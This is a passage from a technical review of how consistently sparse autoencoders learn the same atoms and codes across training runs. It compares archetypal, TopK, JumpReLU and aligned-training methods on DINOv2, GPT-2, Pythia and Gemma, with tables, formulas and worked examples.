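|---|---|---|
| Stability of TopK runs | 0.542 | 0.836 |
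| Atoms | 2,000 | 4,096 |
| Active atoms per token | about 200 | 40 |
| Activations | standardized, according to the paper | scaled to length one |
| Training data | 50 passes through ImageNet | ImageNet, with no token repeated |
| R² | 0.895 | at most 0.78 |

The last figure follows from their squared error of 0.217. Activations of length one have a variance of at most 1, so the SAE leaves at least 21.7% of that variance unexplained. Nelson and colleagues also start the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder, start the offset at the geometric median of the data, and add a loss that revives dead atoms. They found that stability depends heavily on such details.

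The number of active atoms may matter most. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of atoms were stable across seeds with K = 64, about 56% with K = 128 and almost none with K = 256, even after a billion training tokens. The TopK SAEs of Fel and colleagues use a K between 128 and 256. The wider dictionary and the lack of repeated data probably don't explain the higher score, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and shorter training both lower agreement.

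An RA-SAE trained with the newer recipe might also score above 0.927, so the difference between the two papers' scores doesn't measure the archetypal effect. The comparison does show that 0.542 is not a fixed property of TopK SAEs on DINOv2. The best modified SAE that Nelson and colleagues tested reached 0.862, still below the archetypal score, but its runs did not share a starting dictionary.

### Aligned training

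*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the relation between the encoder and the decoder instead of the position of the atoms. Let wᵢ be the row of encoder weights for atom Dᵢ. Adding Dᵢ to an activation while the atom is active raises the atom's coefficient by the inner product wᵢ · Dᵢ, which should equal 1 for an accurate reconstruction.

Ordinary training doesn't enforce this. In SAEs for three language models, Brzozowski and Chung found many atoms with an inner product near 1 and another group near 0. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a similar split in the cosine between encoder rows and atoms, and counts an atom as alive only if this cosine is above 0.1.

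Aligned training fixes the inner product at 1 for every atom. Gradient descent adjusts a free vector aᵢ, and the encoder row follows from it:

wᵢ = aᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ · Dᵢ) / ‖Dᵢ‖²) Dᵢ

For example, if the atom is Dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and aᵢ = (1, 0), their inner product is 0.6. Adding 0.4 times the atom to aᵢ gives wᵢ = (1.24, 0.32), whose inner product with the atom is 1. The method adds no settings to tune.

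Brzozowski and Chung tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms. It improved reconstruction at equal sparsity for ReLU SAEs of all three sizes. In the smallest ReLU SAEs, the share of dead atoms fell from about 20% to nearly zero. Reconstruction was still better when they increased the training data from 50 million to 500 million tokens. Tying the encoder to the decoder completely, an older and stricter rule, also reduced dead atoms but made reconstruction worse.

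There is less evidence on stability, only a plot for Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 atoms and K = 20, in which aligned runs were closer to each other than ordinary runs were throughout training. The paper gives no final scores, and it matches each atom to its nearest neighbour rather than matching atoms one to one. Still, the experiment tests whether runs with different seeds converge, which the 2025 archetypal comparison did not.

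It is also unclear why the method helps. Brzozowski and Chung argue that linking the encoder to the decoder reduces the number of solutions training can reach. But on Gemma, the rule removes only one of the 2,304 degrees of freedom in each encoder row. A row can still be nearly perpendicular to its atom if its norm is large enough. Part of the gain may come from having fewer dead atoms, because a dead atom keeps its random initial direction, which depends on the seed. If 20% of the atoms were dead and matched at 0.1, while the rest matched at 0.9, stability would be 0.74, and reviving all the dead atoms could raise it to 0.9.

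### Which atoms reappear in 96 runs

Most studies compare only a few runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and K = 64, changing only the initial weights. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity to some atom in that run was at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

Few atoms were close to this average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs (stable atoms), and about 10% in at most 5% of them (unstable atoms). The unstable atoms were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, such as words starting with "Tro". Removing unstable atoms damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms. So the atoms that differ between runs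 are mostly the less important ones, at least in this setting. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of atoms were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

| | Active atoms | R² | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
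| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Switching from TopK to JumpReLU removed about two thirds of the unstable atoms and lowered R² by less than one percentage point. Gerasimov and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of the comparison because they couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text. Brzozowski and Chung also found poor reconstruction on Pythia.

In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the atoms could still score well. The same control would be useful for archetypal SAEs. If runs with shared centroids still agreed on a random network, their agreement on a trained network would be weak evidence of what that network has learned.

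### Unstable atoms in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms from different runs occupy much the same subspace, although their individual directions differ. They trained a classifier on one run to recognise unstable atoms by their direction, and it worked almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every atom unstable.

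The subspace has an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable atoms. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The classifier is therefore better evidence than the overlap.

Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show how such a pattern can arise. They created the data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but atoms for the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of atoms work equally well in a plane, so each run found a different one. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove every unstable atom in a real model has the same cause.

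If the data determine a plane but not the atoms within it, and a method returns the same atoms every time, the choice of atoms comes from the method rather than the data. In the earlier example of data around a circle, now with K = 2, one run has compass-point atoms and another has diagonal ones. The first run represents the activation (0, 1) with its north atom alone, so removing that atom leaves nothing. The second uses its north-east and north-west atoms equally, so removing the north-east atom leaves half of the squared length. Removing the whole plane gives the same result in both runs.

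Starting every run from the same centroids could lead them all to learn the same atoms within a subspace, but that wouldn't show that the network itself uses those directions rather than others in the subspace. For such atoms, it would be more accurate to report the subspace than to pick particular directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried selecting atoms that recur across runs without the hull constraint. They pooled the atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable atoms. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one. The brief training also moved some atoms toward less stable directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

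It may be possible to identify unstable atoms with less compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that six statistics from a single run rank a random stable atom above a random unstable one about 87% of the time. Ranking atoms only by how crowded their surroundings are gives the correct order 81% to 86% of the time.

### One dictionary, two codes

Everything so far concerns the atoms. But researchers usually interpret an SAE using its codes, and two runs with identical dictionaries can still produce different codes.

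For example, take K = 2 and four atoms in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first atom plus 3 times the second, and also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both codes are exact and non-negative and use two atoms, but they share no active atoms.

Nelson and colleagues turn this kind of example into an impossibility theorem. They prove that there is a dictionary of unit-length atoms for which codes can be ambiguous even when encoders are continuous, use at most K atoms per activation, and keep the reconstruction error within some limit. If the data use the ambiguous part of this dictionary, then for any such encoder there is a second one that meets the same limits but activates different atoms on some inputs. So even perfect agreement between dictionaries can't guarantee agreement between codes.

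The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs learn them. The dictionary in the proof is rather artificial, since all its atoms lie in a subspace of K dimensions. With K = 40, it could represent only 40 of DINOv2's 768 dimensions. The proof also allows negative coefficients, which TopK SAEs don't have, though the example above shows that non-negative codes can be ambiguous too.

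A second theorem gives conditions under which both atoms and codes must nearly agree. The main one is an approximate restricted isometry property. Take the atoms that are active on either of two activations. For every code z that uses only these atoms, the squared length of the reconstruction must be close to that of the code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This δ is unrelated to the archetypal relaxation bound. The condition fails if the atoms are so similar that they can nearly cancel. The theorem also requires sufficiently varied codes and a very small reconstruction error on every activation. Current SAEs don't come close to meeting the last requirement, so the theorem is more useful as a guide to what to improve. After publication, Nelson and colleagues formalized their proofs in the proof checker Lean and discovered that their assumption about the variety of the codes was too weak.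 The corrected version strengthens it.

### How far codes agree in practice

Nelson and colleagues measure agreement between codes by first matching the atoms of two runs. For each activation, they then divide the number of matched atoms active in both runs by the number active in either. For TopK on DINOv2, this overlap is 0.519, which means the two runs share about 27 of the 40 atoms active in each. On Pythia-160M the overlap is 0.398, or about 23 of 40, although the stability there is 0.813.

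They also tested three modified SAEs. The first allows negative coefficients and keeps the 40 that are largest in absolute value. The second adds a penalty that encourages the isometry property, and the third also computes the code in five steps instead of one. The results on DINOv2 are:

| | Squared error | Stability | Overlap of active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
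| With isometry penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The version whose dictionaries are most similar across runs doesn't have the most similar codes. The version that reconstructs best has the least similar dictionaries and codes.

Choi and colleagues place much of the blame on the encoder. On synthetic data with 3,072 true atoms, a TopK SAE's dictionary matched the truth at 0.982, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.862 with the true ones. Optimizing the code separately for each activation, with the dictionary unchanged, raised this to 0.947. Their own method does this throughout training. On real models it improved the consistency of dictionaries by 17.6% and of codes by 35.9%, compared with the average of six other SAEs. (The average is an easier target than the best of the six.)

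Differences in codes also affect experiments on the network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed an atom's contribution from a vision model's activations, did the same with the matched atom from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. Across three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP, the second removal nearly reproduced the effect of the first for only 12% to 70% of matched pairs. As a check, Li shuffled the encoder rows among a dictionary's atoms without changing the atoms themselves. Every matched pair then had a cosine of 1, but the second removal nearly reproduced the effect of the first for none of them.

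Li also gives a formula that separates the two kinds of agreement. Let c be the cosine between two matched atoms, ρ the cosine between their coefficients across all tokens, and r the total size of the second atom's coefficients relative to the first's. The squared difference between what the two atoms add to the activations, relative to what the first one adds, is:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

If the atoms are identical and equally strong but ρ is 0.5, the error is 1, the same as if the second atom were never active.

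Li counts an error of up to 0.25 as a match. The smallest error any r can give is 1 − (cρ)², so a match requires cρ to be at least 0.866. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.836, the TopK average of Nelson and colleagues, can't match whatever their codes. At the RA-SAE's average of 0.927, a match is possible only if the codes also agree closely, with ρ at least 0.93.

### Near-duplicate atoms in archetypal dictionaries

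Archetypal SAEs may be especially prone to disagreement between codes, because the two most similar atoms in the RA-SAE's dictionary have a cosine of 0.973. Suppose one run uses the first of these atoms for rabbits' ears, with coefficient z, and another run uses the second. For atoms of length one, the squared difference between their contributions is:

‖zD₁ − zD₂‖² = z²(2 − 2 × 0.973) = 0.054z²

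The swap adds a squared error of only 5.4% of the atom's squared contribution. If the atom supplies 1% of an activation's squared length and the rest of the reconstruction is exact, the total error rises by about 0.05% of that squared length. Training therefore favors neither atom strongly, and the encoder's random starting weights could determine which one is used. The two runs could have identical dictionaries, with a stability of 1, but use different atoms for ears. For the closest pair in the TopK dictionary, with a cosine of 0.728, the same swap would add a squared error of 54% of the atom's squared contribution.

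However, coherence describes only the closest pair of atoms, so the problem may barely affect the rest of the dictionary. The distribution of each atom's cosine with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary would show how common near-duplicates are.

None of these studies reports a measurement of code agreement for archetypal SAEs. Fel and colleagues report two code scores, connectivity and negative interference, but each describes a single run. Brzozowski and Chung compared only dictionaries, and Nelson, Choi and Li did not test the archetypal SAE.

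To measure code agreement, anyone with two saved archetypal runs would only need to pass the same images through both and compare the active atoms. The right baseline would be ordinary TopK SAEs that start from the same centroids, so that any difference in code agreement comes from the constraint.
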